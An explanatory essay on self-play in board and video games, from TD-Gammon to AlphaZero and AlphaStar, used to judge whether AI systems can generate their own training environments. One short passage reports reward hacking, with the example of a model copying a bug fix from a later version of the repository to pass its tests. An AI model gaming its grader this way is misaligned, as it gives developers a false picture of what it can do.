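# Self-play and learner-generated curricula as a precedent for AI systems that make their own training environments

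## What it means for a learner to produce its own training environment

Most machine-learning systems learn from material that people made. A spam filter learns from emails that people have marked as spam, and a language model learns first from a large body of human writing. In self-play, a system instead learns from games or other exchanges with copies of itself, and each round of play supplies the material for the next round of training. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, places self-play at the end of a long line of methods that began with hand-written rules of thumb and led to programs that choose their own examples. The best-known cases are AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, both from the AI company DeepMind. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes how AlphaZero became superhuman at chess,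 Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without learning from any human games.

A learner can make its own training material by playing against itself, or by generating the worlds it acts in, the problems it tries to solve, or the tests that mark its answers. An *endogenous training environment* is a training task or world, including its feedback, produced by the learning system rather than by people. A *curriculum* is the sequence of tasks a learner trains on, usually one that keeps pace with its ability. Some forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that AI systems doing AI research will produce environments and curricula for their successors, and AlphaZero is often cited as the precedent. How good a precedent it is depends on which parts of its training AlphaZero produced itself.

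Self-play dates back to at least the 1950s. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) had two versions of a checkers program play each other. The program could learn to outplay him within eight or ten hours of machine time, though it chose which features of the board to consider from a list he had written. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) started a backgammon network from random settings and had it play 200,000 games against itself. It then roughly matched Neurogammon, his earlier program that had learned from recorded expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the self-taught network brought it close to the best human players.

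### Reinforcement learning in a game of five matches

TD-Gammon and its successors use reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts, receives a numerical score for how well it did, and adjusts. Tesauro contrasts this with supervised learning, where a teacher gives the correct output for every input.

In a simple game, two players start with five matches and take turns removing one or two. Whoever takes the last match wins. The *state* is what a player needs to know to choose a move, which here is the number of matches left. An *action* is taking one match or two. The *reward* is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given only when the game ends. A *policy* is the rule a player uses to choose actions, such as "toss a coin between one and two". The *value* of a state is the average final reward for the player to move, given the policies in use.

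Suppose both sides choose their moves by coin toss. With one match left, the player to move takes it and wins, so that state has a value of +1. With two left, the player wins half the time by taking both and loses half the time by leaving one for the opponent, so the value is 0. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so a state's value to the learner is the negative of its value to the opponent. With three left, taking one leaves the opponent a state worth 0, and taking two leaves a state worth +1 to the opponent and therefore −1 to the learner, for an average of −0.5. The same arithmetic gives +0.25 for four matches and +0.125 for five.

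The learner can now act on these numbers. From five matches, it should take two, because leaving the opponent on three is worth +0.5 to the learner, while taking one and leaving four is worth −0.25. From four it should take one, which again leaves three. Always leaving a multiple of three is perfect play, and the learner got there from the results of coin tosses. If both sides adopt the new policy, the value of the three-match state drops from −0.5 to −1, because every move from it now loses. Better play has made the estimates more accurate, and in a bigger game those estimates would improve play again.

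Bigger games have too many states to work through one by one. Tesauro puts the number of backgammon positions above 10^20. The learner therefore estimates values from the results of many games and uses a neural network to generalize those estimates to positions it hasn't seen. It also has to work out which of perhaps fifty moves contributed to a win, a problem called temporal credit assignment. In many tasks rewards arrive along the way, so value becomes the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁ and r₂ are the rewards at successive steps and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

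### Four things a training run needs

The five-match learner had no teacher, but it started with a *world*, a *task* and a *verifier*. In its world, matches stay gone once somebody takes them. Its task was to win from a pile of five, and its verifier was the rule that whoever takes the last match wins. It had no *examples of good behaviour*, which many training runs also use. Here, those would be the recorded games of somebody who knew the trick with threes.

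AI companies use the same parts to train language models. Barber and Denain, who gathered views from 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment as the set of actions open to the model plus whatever determines their effects, such as files or a simulated application. A task is an instruction together with a grader. In a typical case, the environment is a code repository with the tools to edit it, the task is to fix a bug, and the grader runs tests and checks that they pass. The fourth part is known in the industry as "gold trajectories", which are successful attempts that a person has checked and that a company can train a model to imitate.

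In *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, Jiang (2023) distinguishes two assumptions. The Data Assumption is that someone provides the data for the task in advance, and the Problem Assumption is that the designer specifies the task itself in advance. Supervised learning makes both. Reinforcement learning ordinarily makes only the Problem Assumption, and Jiang says this is also true of the famous game-playing results.

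So "no human data" can mean fairly little. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues carefully say that AlphaGo Zero learned without human data, guidance or domain knowledge "beyond game rules". But in Go the rules supply three of the four ingredients, and AlphaGo Zero did without the fourth. The rules determine how each move changes the board, set the starting position and the object of the game, and decide who has won.

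In self-play, the learner helps determine its own tasks. The rules of Go set the empty board, but the later positions the program practises on depend on how it and its copy play, and the copy gets stronger as the learner does. Barber and Denain explain that a language model learns nothing from a task if all its attempts succeed or all of them fail, and several of the people they spoke to wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent before they would train on a task. Playing an opponent of exactly equal strength is a convenient way to avoid both extremes without extra effort or anyone having to judge what the learner is ready for.

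The table shows who supplies what in the cases so far and in the environments from Jiang's thesis. In the thesis, an automatic method chooses a simulator's settings, such as the position of the walls in a maze, to keep the tasks at the edge of the learner's ability.

| Training run | World | Tasks | Verifier | Examples of good behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurogammon | None needed | Positions from expert games | Match with the expert's label | People |
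| TD-Gammon (raw board) and AlphaGo Zero | People, through the rules | People set the game; self-play picks the positions | People, through the rules | None |
| Language model fixing bugs | People | People | People, through tests | Optional |
| Jiang's generated mazes | People write the simulator | The training method picks the settings | People, through a reward rule | None |

The learner does not supply its own verifier in any row of the table. The verifier column deserves the most attention because a learner with a faulty verifier gets better at something other than the task. The most consistent worry in Barber and Denain's interviews was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the work. For example, a model asked to fix a bug may look up the fix in a later version of the same repository.

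### Why forecasters care who makes the environments

In a *software intelligence explosion*, AI systems improve AI software, which accelerates AI progress without matching growth in computing hardware. One objection is that training also needs data, which people make slowly. Forethought's essay *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the fullest recent reply, splits this objection into three. A developer might run short of data *quantity* (more of the same kind), *quality* (the same skills at a higher standard) or *coverage* (skills that are missing altogether).

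Self-made environments matter for raising quality. Forethought observes that developers now do this mostly by extracting what skilled people already know. They pay experts for step-by-step demonstrations and turn existing human-built software into exercises. Above the level of the best humans, there is nothing left to extract, so AI systems would have to construct the material from scratch. Forethought expects them to manage this, with some loss of speed. They could think for a long time to produce good demonstrations, write tests and marking schemes, and design new environments. AI would then fill every column of the table.

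Research engineers at AI companies already make training environments as part of their job, so automating AI research means automating some of that work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, lists building simulation environments and generating datasets among their ordinary tasks. One workshop participant, an employee of a leading AI company, described using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new reinforcement learning environments, far more than one person could have built by hand.

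That anecdote concerns quantity, but the people who buy and sell environments mostly worry about quality. One founder told Barber and Denain that keeping up quality while scaling was the main bottleneck, and a researcher at a lab complained that AI tools had produced buggy imitation websites that were useless for training. Prices also suggest that quality is the harder problem. A single task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. The environment company Mechanize estimates that a developer then spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a cheap task that turns out to be broken can waste more money than it saved. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for several leading developers, says in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*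 that the work depends heavily on human experts, who are in limited supply.

It is unclear from the outside how much an automated researcher could ease the shortage of experts. More AI labour might help a great deal if experts are scarce because checking is tedious, but more model-written environments will not help much if they are scarce because they have knowledge that no model has.

### The argument from precedent

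This is the point at which AlphaZero enters the debate, and it enters in two different roles. Transformer offers it as an example of what a system can do with billions of cheap attempts in an artificial world. Forethought uses it chiefly to separate a trained network from the algorithm that trained it: a network that has learned chess plays Go badly, but the same algorithm can learn either game. The second use concerns transfer between subjects. The first is closer to the question of where training material comes from, and it suggests an argument that neither piece spells out as a series of steps:

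1. AlphaZero became superhuman with no human games to learn from.
2. AI research resembles board games in the respects that made this possible.
3. Therefore automated AI research need not wait for human data.

The first premise is sound if "no human games" is taken literally, to mean that people withheld only examples of good behaviour. But the conclusion uses a broader notion of human data. By Forethought's own account, what a developer might run out of includes the environments people build as well as the demonstrations they record. The second premise has to cover that whole difference. Either AI research, like Go, comes with a world, a stock of tasks and a verifier that take very few resources to use, or AI systems must be able to make those things well. The second premise is therefore the one to test, and because the evidence on it is mixed, it is worth going through case by case.

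Samuel chose checkers in part because its rules were definite and known, and he noted that many economically important problems don't meet that condition. He thought a program might in principle learn the rules as it went along, but he considered that a complication to leave for later.

AI research, however, looks better suited to self-made training environments than most real-world jobs. Much of it is code, which a computer can run and test, and developers work in the real setting, so they can see where a model fails and build exercises to match. Forethought adds a more general reason for optimism, which is that setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. This is true of many problems in mathematics and programming, but less obviously true of deciding which of two research directions deserves next year's computing budget.

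Reed (2026) makes this objection most forcefully in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Reed argues that for most tasks the written record contains descriptions and advice but no trace of anyone doing the task, so training a language model on it resembles trying to "train AlphaZero on chess commentary rather than games of chess". Reed does not think simulation can fill the gap either, because a system that does not yet understand a task cannot tell whether it is getting better at it. But Reed's main target is the step from automated AI research to skill at everything else, and the essay makes an exception for code, where the text people left behind is the task itself. As an objection to the second premise, the argument therefore applies only to the parts of AI research that are not code. Toner and colleagues list several: forming hypotheses, designing experiments, making sense of unexpected results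 and deciding which ideas get computing time. It may take months to learn whether a researcher's choice on any of these was right, whereas a game of Go ends with a score.

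## AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

A game of Go lasts about two hundred moves but is scored only at the end, which makes temporal credit assignment hard. AlphaGo Zero learns more from each game by running a search before every move and training on the search's output as well as the final result. AlphaZero applies almost the same method to chess, shogi and Go.

### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. Its input is the current board, the seven boards before it and the colour to play. It has two outputs. One, *p*, is a list of probabilities, with an entry for each of the 361 points on the board and one for passing. The other, *v*, is a forecast of the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random weights, so at first both outputs are useless. Training, as Silver and colleagues describe it, then repeats these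 steps:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations with the help of *p* and *v* and returns a new list of move probabilities, π.
2. The program chooses its move from π. For the first 30 moves it chooses at random in proportion to π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays whichever move the search tried most often.
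3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. The result *z* is +1 for every position where the eventual winner was to move and −1 for the rest.
4. The program saves each position together with its π and its *z*.
5. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring *p* closer to π and *v* closer to *z*. The updated network then guides the search in later games.

The adjustment in step 5 reduces a quantity called the loss:

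l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the forecast. The second multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move, sums the results and reverses the sign. It is smallest when *p* equals π. In the last term, θ stands for the network's weights and *c* is a small constant (0.0001). This term mildly penalizes large weights, which makes the network less likely to memorize its training data.

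DeepMind added safeguards to this loop. Training draws on positions from the latest 500,000 games, so the network doesn't learn only from its latest version's play. Every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and it starts generating the training games only if it wins more than 55 percent of them. The program also mixes random noise into *p* at the start of each search, so that the search may try even moves the network rates very low.

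### How the search chooses what to explore

Each search consists of 1,600 simulations. A simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches a position new to the search. The network evaluates that position once, and the program adds the resulting *v* to a running average for every move along the line. Many earlier Go programs judged a position partly by playing fast, rough games from it to the end. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) lists dropping this practice as one of the main changes from previous versions.

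At every step down the line, the search selects the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + c_puct · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

*Q* is the average value of the simulations that have gone through the move from position *s*. *P* is the network's prior probability for the move, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The sum under the square root is the total number of visits to all legal moves *b*. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has tried few times. The bonus shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the choice depends increasingly on *Q*. The constant c_puct scales the bonus.

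After the simulations, the program converts the visit counts into π. In the opening moves of a game, each candidate move's share of π equals its share of the visits.

Take a position with three legal moves, for which the network's priors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. After 1,600 simulations, the search has made the following visits:

| Move | Network's prior (p) | Visits | New target (π) | Bonus at the end, if c_puct = 1 |
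|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 400 | 0.25 | 0.060 |
| B | 0.3 | 1,120 | 0.70 | 0.011 |
| C | 0.1 | 80 | 0.05 | 0.049 |

If all three moves had looked equally good, the visits would have settled close to the priors, with 480 for B, but B received more than twice that. The search always picks the move with the highest total, so the totals tend to become equal. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) illustrates this tendency. For the totals in this example to be equal, B's average value must be about 0.05 higher than A's and 0.04 higher than C's. This small but persistent advantage was enough for B to overtake A, whose prior was twice as high. The priors still mattered. C has a slightly higher average value than A but received only a fifth as many visits because the network gave it a low prior.

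Training moves the network's move probabilities *p* from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) towards the search probabilities π, (0.25, 0.70, 0.05). One update covers only a small part of this distance, because the same weights must also work for every other position. For this position, the second term of the loss is 1.09 before the update and would be 0.75 if *p* matched π exactly. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64.

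B remains the target even if the player goes on to lose the game, because AlphaGo Zero's search sets a separate target for each position. This is a big change from the original AlphaGo, which Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained partly by self-play without a search. Their method made every move in a won game more likely and every move in a lost game less likely, and relied on millions of games to average out the errors from rewarding bad moves and penalizing good ones.

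### Why the target is better than the network that produced it

A network can learn from a search that relies on the same network because the search adds information from the rules of the game. The search uses a program that computes exactly what the board will look like after any sequence of moves, so the network can evaluate later positions, where the consequences of a move are easier to see. For example, recognizing that a group of stones is gone is much easier than foreseeing its capture five moves earlier. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the rules determine the exact result, and the network's evaluation isn't needed.

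Averaging over the positions in each branch also helps, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, because a neural network's erratic errors then tend to cancel out. A traditional chess search, which assumes best play by both sides, tends to pass the largest error up to the top of the tree.

A more precise account comes from Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*. They prove that the visit shares track the solution to a standard optimization problem, which is to find the probabilities *y* that maximize

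q · y − λ KL(p, y)

*q* lists the search's value estimates for the moves, so q · y is the average value of a move chosen according to *y*. KL measures how far *y* departs from the network's probabilities, and it is zero when the two are the same. The weight λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of simulations. The search therefore favors the most valuable policy that stays reasonably close to the network's, and that policy can depart further as the number of simulations grows.

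The exact solution therefore can't be worse than the network's policy by the search's own estimates. Keeping *p* unchanged is always an option and carries no penalty, so anything that beats it must have at least as high an average value. But this guarantee depends on the value estimates, and if they are wrong, the search may move the policy in the wrong direction. *z* protects against this by providing a check on the forecasts after every game, using a result that the network had no part in deciding.

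The approximation also needs enough simulations, and it needs more when there are more legal moves. Grill and colleagues point out that a good move found late in a short search has no time to collect visits, and that a move the search never tries can't gain from it. AlphaZero's method performs much worse when the number of simulations is small compared with the number of legal moves. Their alternative, which computes the exact solution, still performed well with few simulations.

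Search greatly improved AlphaGo Zero's play. Silver and colleagues measured playing strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 percent of games. The final network scored 3,055 when it played its most probable move, and 5,185 when it guided a search. Even without search, it was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), the version that defeated the European champion in 2015. The network had learned much of what earlier searches found, and it can keep learning from search as long as search plays better than the network alone.

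### The three-day and 40-day runs

DeepMind's first full training run of AlphaGo Zero started from random play and lasted about three days without human intervention. The program played 4.9 million games against itself, spending about 0.4 seconds on each search. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after several months of training. After 72 hours, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0 under the same conditions as the Lee Sedol match.

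AlphaGo Zero played the match on a single machine with four tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48 TPUs. DeepMind used 64 graphics processors and 19 ordinary servers to update the network during training. These figures don't include the machines that generated the self-play games. In the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results*, McAllester (2020) estimates that the run fit about eight years of thinking time into three days, which would take roughly a thousand searches running at once.

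AlphaGo Zero learned in a recognizable order that nobody had planned. After three hours it tried greedily to capture stones, much as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of which groups of stones can survive, and by 70 hours it was playing balanced games with several battles at once. It rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later abandoned some of them for previously unknown variations. Silver and colleagues were surprised that it understood "ladders" only much later in training, since people learn this capturing pattern very early. It also improved smoothly, without the cycles and sudden forgetting that earlier research on self-play had led people to expect.

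The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. AlphaGo Zero then beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design but started from human games and kept some hand-designed features. The result shows that a program can play this well without either, but not how much either one limited Master.

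A cleaner comparison is between the three-day AlphaGo Zero and a network of the same design that DeepMind trained to imitate human players, using games from KGS, an online Go server. The imitator played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours. By the end of training, AlphaGo Zero was much stronger but predicted professional players' moves less accurately, at 49.0 percent against the imitator's 54.3 percent, which suggests that it was playing a somewhat different kind of Go. Silver and colleagues' table shows that AlphaGo Zero predicted the winners of professional games with less error, 0.177 against 0.207, although their text says the imitator predicted them better.

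The experiment compares a fixed set of human games with a supply of self-play games that improves as the learner does. It is good evidence that imitation limits how well a program can play Go. It is weaker evidence on whether human games would be a useful starting point, though the imitator's early lead suggests that they would save some time. Silver and colleagues say that training without them takes just a few more hours.

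Some of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee came from changes that human researchers made to the network design, rather than from self-play. In one test, DeepMind trained four network designs on the same set of AlphaGo Zero's games. Switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the two networks used in earlier versions into one added around 600 more.

### How much data self-play replaced

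The original AlphaGo learned to predict moves from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games between strong amateurs on KGS, an average of about 184 positions per game. If AlphaGo Zero's games were of similar length, its three-day run produced around 900 million positions and its 40-day run more than 5 billion, about 30 and 180 times as many as the human games contained. Each self-play position also came with the results of a 1,600-simulation search, whereas the human records included only the move played.

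Human games had already proved too few to train one part of the original AlphaGo. When Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network to predict winners from the KGS games, it memorized them. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. Positions from the same game are nearly identical and share one result, so the millions of positions provided far fewer independent examples. The team then generated 30 million self-play games and took one position from each, which reduced the error on new positions to 0.234. AlphaGo Zero extended this reliance on self-play games to the whole program.

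The original AlphaGo also shows that more self-play doesn't always produce a better guide for search. Its self-play network won over 80 percent of games against the network trained to imitate people, but the full program played better when the imitation network suggested moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a variety of promising moves, while the self-play network had concentrated on a single best one. AlphaGo Zero's targets preserve some of that variety, because π records how the search distributed its visits among all the moves.

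### From AlphaGo Zero to AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero still contained several elements specific to Go. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) removed most of them.

A Go board looks the same after a rotation or reflection, and AlphaGo Zero used this to turn each position into eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move only forward, so AlphaZero does not use it. AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which is enough for a game without draws, while AlphaZero estimates the average outcome, counting a draw as 0. AlphaZero also drops the 400-game test for new networks, so the latest network always generates the training games. Instead of tuning the search for each game, it uses the same settings for all three, except for the amount of exploration noise and the schedule that controls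 the size of each training update.

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's basic network design, although that design suits Go better than chess. The network detects local patterns that mean the same thing anywhere on the board, but a chess queen can cross the whole board in one move. The method still worked, and repeated training runs reached similar strength.

In chess, AlphaZero played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, and still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time. In shogi, it won 91.2 percent of games against Elmo, the 2017 computer champion. Both matches allowed three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. The 2017 preprint had reported a chess match of 100 games at a fixed minute per move, in which AlphaZero won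 28 games and drew 72.

In Go, AlphaZero won 61 percent of games against the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues take this as evidence that a general method can match one that exploits the symmetry of the board. But AlphaZero needed much more self-play to reach that level, as the table shows, and it did not face the stronger 40-day version.

| Run | Self-play games | Simulations per move | Training time | Result |
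|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 3 days | 100–0 against AlphaGo Lee |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 29 million | 1,600 | 40 days | 89–11 against AlphaGo Master |
| AlphaZero, chess | 44 million | 800 | 9 hours | 155 wins, 839 draws and 6 losses against Stockfish |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 24 million | 800 | 12 hours | 91.2% of games against Elmo |
| AlphaZero, Go | 140 million | 800 | 13 days | 61% of games against the 3-day AlphaGo Zero |

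The Go figures come from the final version of the paper. The preprint gave 21 million games and 34 hours for the same number of training steps. Yamashita pointed out the difference on a computer Go mailing list and asked whether one of the figures was a misprint. The chess and shogi figures did not change.

The training times are short because DeepMind used so many processors. About 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the games and only 16 second-generation TPUs trained the network, so almost all of the hardware went into producing training material. Nine hours of chess on 5,000 chips is 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years of work for one chip. The Go run took about 178 chip-years.

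DeepMind used the same algorithm for all three games but trained a separate network for each, starting from random weights. People also had to write a rules program for each game to list the legal moves, update the board, recognize the end of the game and score it. The search used this program at every step of every simulation.

The AlphaZero team also had to decide how to present each game to the network. A Go position takes 17 grids of numbers, a chess position 119 and a shogi position 362, including grids for details such as castling rights and captured pieces. The network chooses among 362 possible moves in Go, 4,672 in chess and 11,259 in shogi. Performance doesn't seem to have depended much on these choices. When the team tried a simpler way of listing the moves in chess and shogi, training was slightly slower and the final strength almost identical. But someone who knew the rules still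 had to make the choices, and a fourth game would have needed its own rules program and encoding, and another training run starting from random play.

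## Which features of board games made human data unnecessary

Go, chess and shogi share five features that let AlphaZero learn without human games. Results from self-play on games that lack some of these features give a fairly good idea of which ones matter and why.

### The five features

The most obvious feature is that a short program can compute the board after any move, almost instantly and without error. AlphaZero's search depends on this simulator. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run used roughly 1.4 trillion simulations, which would take 45,000 years at one second each. The notes to a Dwarkesh Podcast episode on AlphaGo contrast search, which provides a training target at every move, with training a language model on final answers alone, where training has to identify which of 100,000 or more tokens (pieces of text) led to success.

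The rules are also fixed and complete. They don't change during training, so a lesson learned early doesn't go out of date, and nothing outside them affects the result. A programmer only has to write them down once.

Every game ends with an unambiguous score. Human Go players usually finish by agreeing on which stones are dead, which takes judgement. Computer Go avoids this by using the Tromp-Taylor rules, a formal version that lets a program count the score mechanically.

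The fourth feature is two-player zero-sum play. Self-play always gives the learner an opponent of matching strength, and the zero-sum structure adds a standard of good play. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) explains that well-designed self-play methods converge on a minimax equilibrium in these games. In a balanced game, a player who follows that equilibrium won't lose on average, whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, the equilibrium is to play each option at random a third of the time, which breaks even on average against any opponent. A learner can therefore aim at good play without knowing how people play.

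Finally, the training game and the target game are the same. AlphaZero practised chess under the same rules it later played by in matches, whereas a robot that learns to walk in a simulator has to cope with the simulator's inaccuracies when it walks in the real world.

### What people built in

DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero as starting "tabula rasa", or from a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disagreed. Marcus, a cognitive scientist, treats a system's abilities as a function of four things:

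cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a*, *r* and *k* stand for built-in algorithms, ways of representing the problem and knowledge, and *e* stands for experience. A blank slate would have no *r* or *k* and almost no *a*. AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all three. Its programmers gave it tree search, the structure of the board, the rules, a network suited to local patterns and a procedure that exploited the board's symmetry. Marcus points out that DeepMind's earlier system for Atari video games had much less built in. It received only the screen, the score and the possible joystick moves, and it did no tree search.

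This is a fair criticism of the phrase "tabula rasa", but the main result still holds. Human games belong to *e*, and AlphaGo Zero did replace that part. Some of the built-in items also turned out to be optional. AlphaZero worked without the symmetry procedure, though tree search has been harder to remove.

Marcus also reads AlphaZero's results more narrowly, as showing that its methods may well suffice for "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games". Two of those conditions are stricter than necessary, because chance and hidden information can make learning harder, but neither by itself makes human data necessary. Backgammon players roll dice, yet TD-Gammon came close to the best human players without learning from expert games. Poker hides each player's cards, and Bakhtin and colleagues list it among the games in which self-play has succeeded without human data.

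### Searching without the rules

DeepMind's MuZero replaced the rules program in the search with a learned model of the game. The model predicts everything the search needs: the reward, the likely good moves and the value of the position. MuZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi this way, and it also learned to play 57 Atari games without being given the rules.

MuZero partly addresses one of Marcus's complaints, that AlphaZero relied entirely on programmers to embed the rules of each game. But MuZero still learned by playing the real game, which determined the result of each move and supplied the true score from which MuZero learned to predict rewards and values. Without those results, its model of Go could have become wrong, and nothing in training would have corrected it.

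With 800 simulations per move, AlphaZero applies the game's rules at least 800 times before each move, while MuZero uses the real game about once per move. Self-play can therefore work with a simulator that is too slow for search, provided it is fast enough to play millions of games and its results are correct.

### StarCraft II and the problem of finding good moves

StarCraft II is a war game in which two players gather resources, build bases and command armies in real time. It has an exact simulator (the game itself), a clear winner and zero-sum play. But each player sees only what their own units can see, so a player who wants to look ahead doesn't know which position to start from. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes DeepMind's program AlphaStar, which does no search. It learns mainly from wins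 and losses in games of thousands of actions, with about 10^26 possible choices at each step.

This makes new strategies very hard to discover. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a program that has learned to fight well with ground units. Aircraft might work even better, but the program will use them clumsily at first and lose more games, so training discourages building them. A program that explores at random is very unlikely to find the long sequence of steps needed to use aircraft well.

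Human players had already found those sequences. DeepMind first trained AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent. Imitation alone placed it above 84 percent of ranked players. During the self-play that followed, DeepMind penalized it for departing from the policy it had learned by imitation and, in some games, gave it extra reward for following a build order (the order in which a player makes buildings and units) taken from a human game. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of players.

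To measure how much the human games contributed, Vinyals and colleagues trained simpler versions of AlphaStar on a single map with a single pairing of StarCraft's playable races:

| Use of human games | Test Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without self-play | 936 |
| Imitation, then self-play | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human build orders | 1,540 |

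On this scale a program that never acts scores 0, and the game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418. Self-play without human data therefore did worse than the weakest opponent a beginner can choose. When imitation was used only as a starting point, self-play added just 84 points. Keeping the learner close to human play throughout training produced the big gain. These runs were short, so they don't rule out self-play from scratch in StarCraft, but it was clearly a long way from working.

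Hand-designed rewards are another remedy besides human data. OpenAI Five, which defeated a professional team at the video game Dota 2, learned without human games, but its developers simplified some of the rules and added rewards for useful intermediate steps. Its training therefore still relied on people's knowledge of good play.

### How self-play can go round in circles

Playing an opponent of equal strength does not guarantee progress. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that always plays rock and trains against a copy of itself discovers paper, which wins every time. Against a copy that plays paper, it discovers scissors, and against a copy that plays scissors, it returns to rock. Each version beats the one before, but after three rounds the learner is back where it started.

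StarCraft has many such loops, in which strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. One remedy is *fictitious self-play*, in which the learner trains against all its past versions instead of only the latest. In rock-paper-scissors this removes the reward for simply beating the last opponent, and the average of the learner's choices approaches a third each. Vinyals and colleagues found it wasteful in StarCraft, because many of the games are against old versions that the learner already beats almost every time. They therefore chose past opponents with a probability proportional to

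(1 − x)^p

where *x* is the learner's chance of beating that opponent and *p* controls how strongly the choice favors difficult ones. If there are three past versions, which the learner beats 90, 50 and 10 percent of the time, and *p* is 1, it plays them in 7, 33 and 60 percent of its games. For learners that were struggling, DeepMind used x(1 − x) instead, which favors evenly matched opponents and gives 21, 58 and 21 percent.

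DeepMind also trained "exploiters", programs built only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Together they formed a league of almost 900 saved players. In the short test runs, plain self-play reached an Elo rating of 1,519, close to the mixed method's 1,540, but it lost more of its ability to beat earlier versions of itself. Against the past version it did worst against, its win rate averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mixed method. Adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main program's rating to 1,824.

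AlphaGo Zero had none of this machinery and still improved smoothly, possibly because Go has fewer loops among strong players than StarCraft does. Self-play against a single current copy worked in Go, but it can't be assumed to work elsewhere, even in other zero-sum games.

### Diplomacy with two players and with seven

Diplomacy is a board game in which European powers compete for 34 supply centers. All players write down orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A player often has more than 10^20 possible combinations of orders in a turn. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

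Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA without human games. AlphaZero's tree search doesn't work properly when players move simultaneously, so DORA searches one turn ahead and estimates an equilibrium among a small set of candidate orders for each player. The network that proposes these candidates can leave out good orders, so DORA also tries small changes to the best candidates, such as new orders for a few neighboring units, and keeps those that improve the result.

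DORA first learned a two-player version, France against Austria. Over 26 games against top human players, it scored 78 percent after a statistical adjustment for luck, even though those players could practise against it as much as they liked. Like StarCraft, Diplomacy has an enormous number of possible actions, but everyone can see the whole board, so the program can try out a turn before committing to it. DORA could therefore find good moves by calculation, while AlphaStar needed human examples. The games differ in other ways, notably in length, so the comparison is only suggestive.

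The full game has seven players. It is still zero-sum, because the players divide a fixed total score, but the minimax guarantee no longer applies with more than two players. Players must cooperate temporarily to make progress, and they must do so in compatible ways. Suppose two players want to take a province from a third. One unit has to attack and the other has to support it with an order that matches the attack exactly. Either player can be the one to attack, but both must expect the same arrangement, because if each expects the other to attack, neither will.

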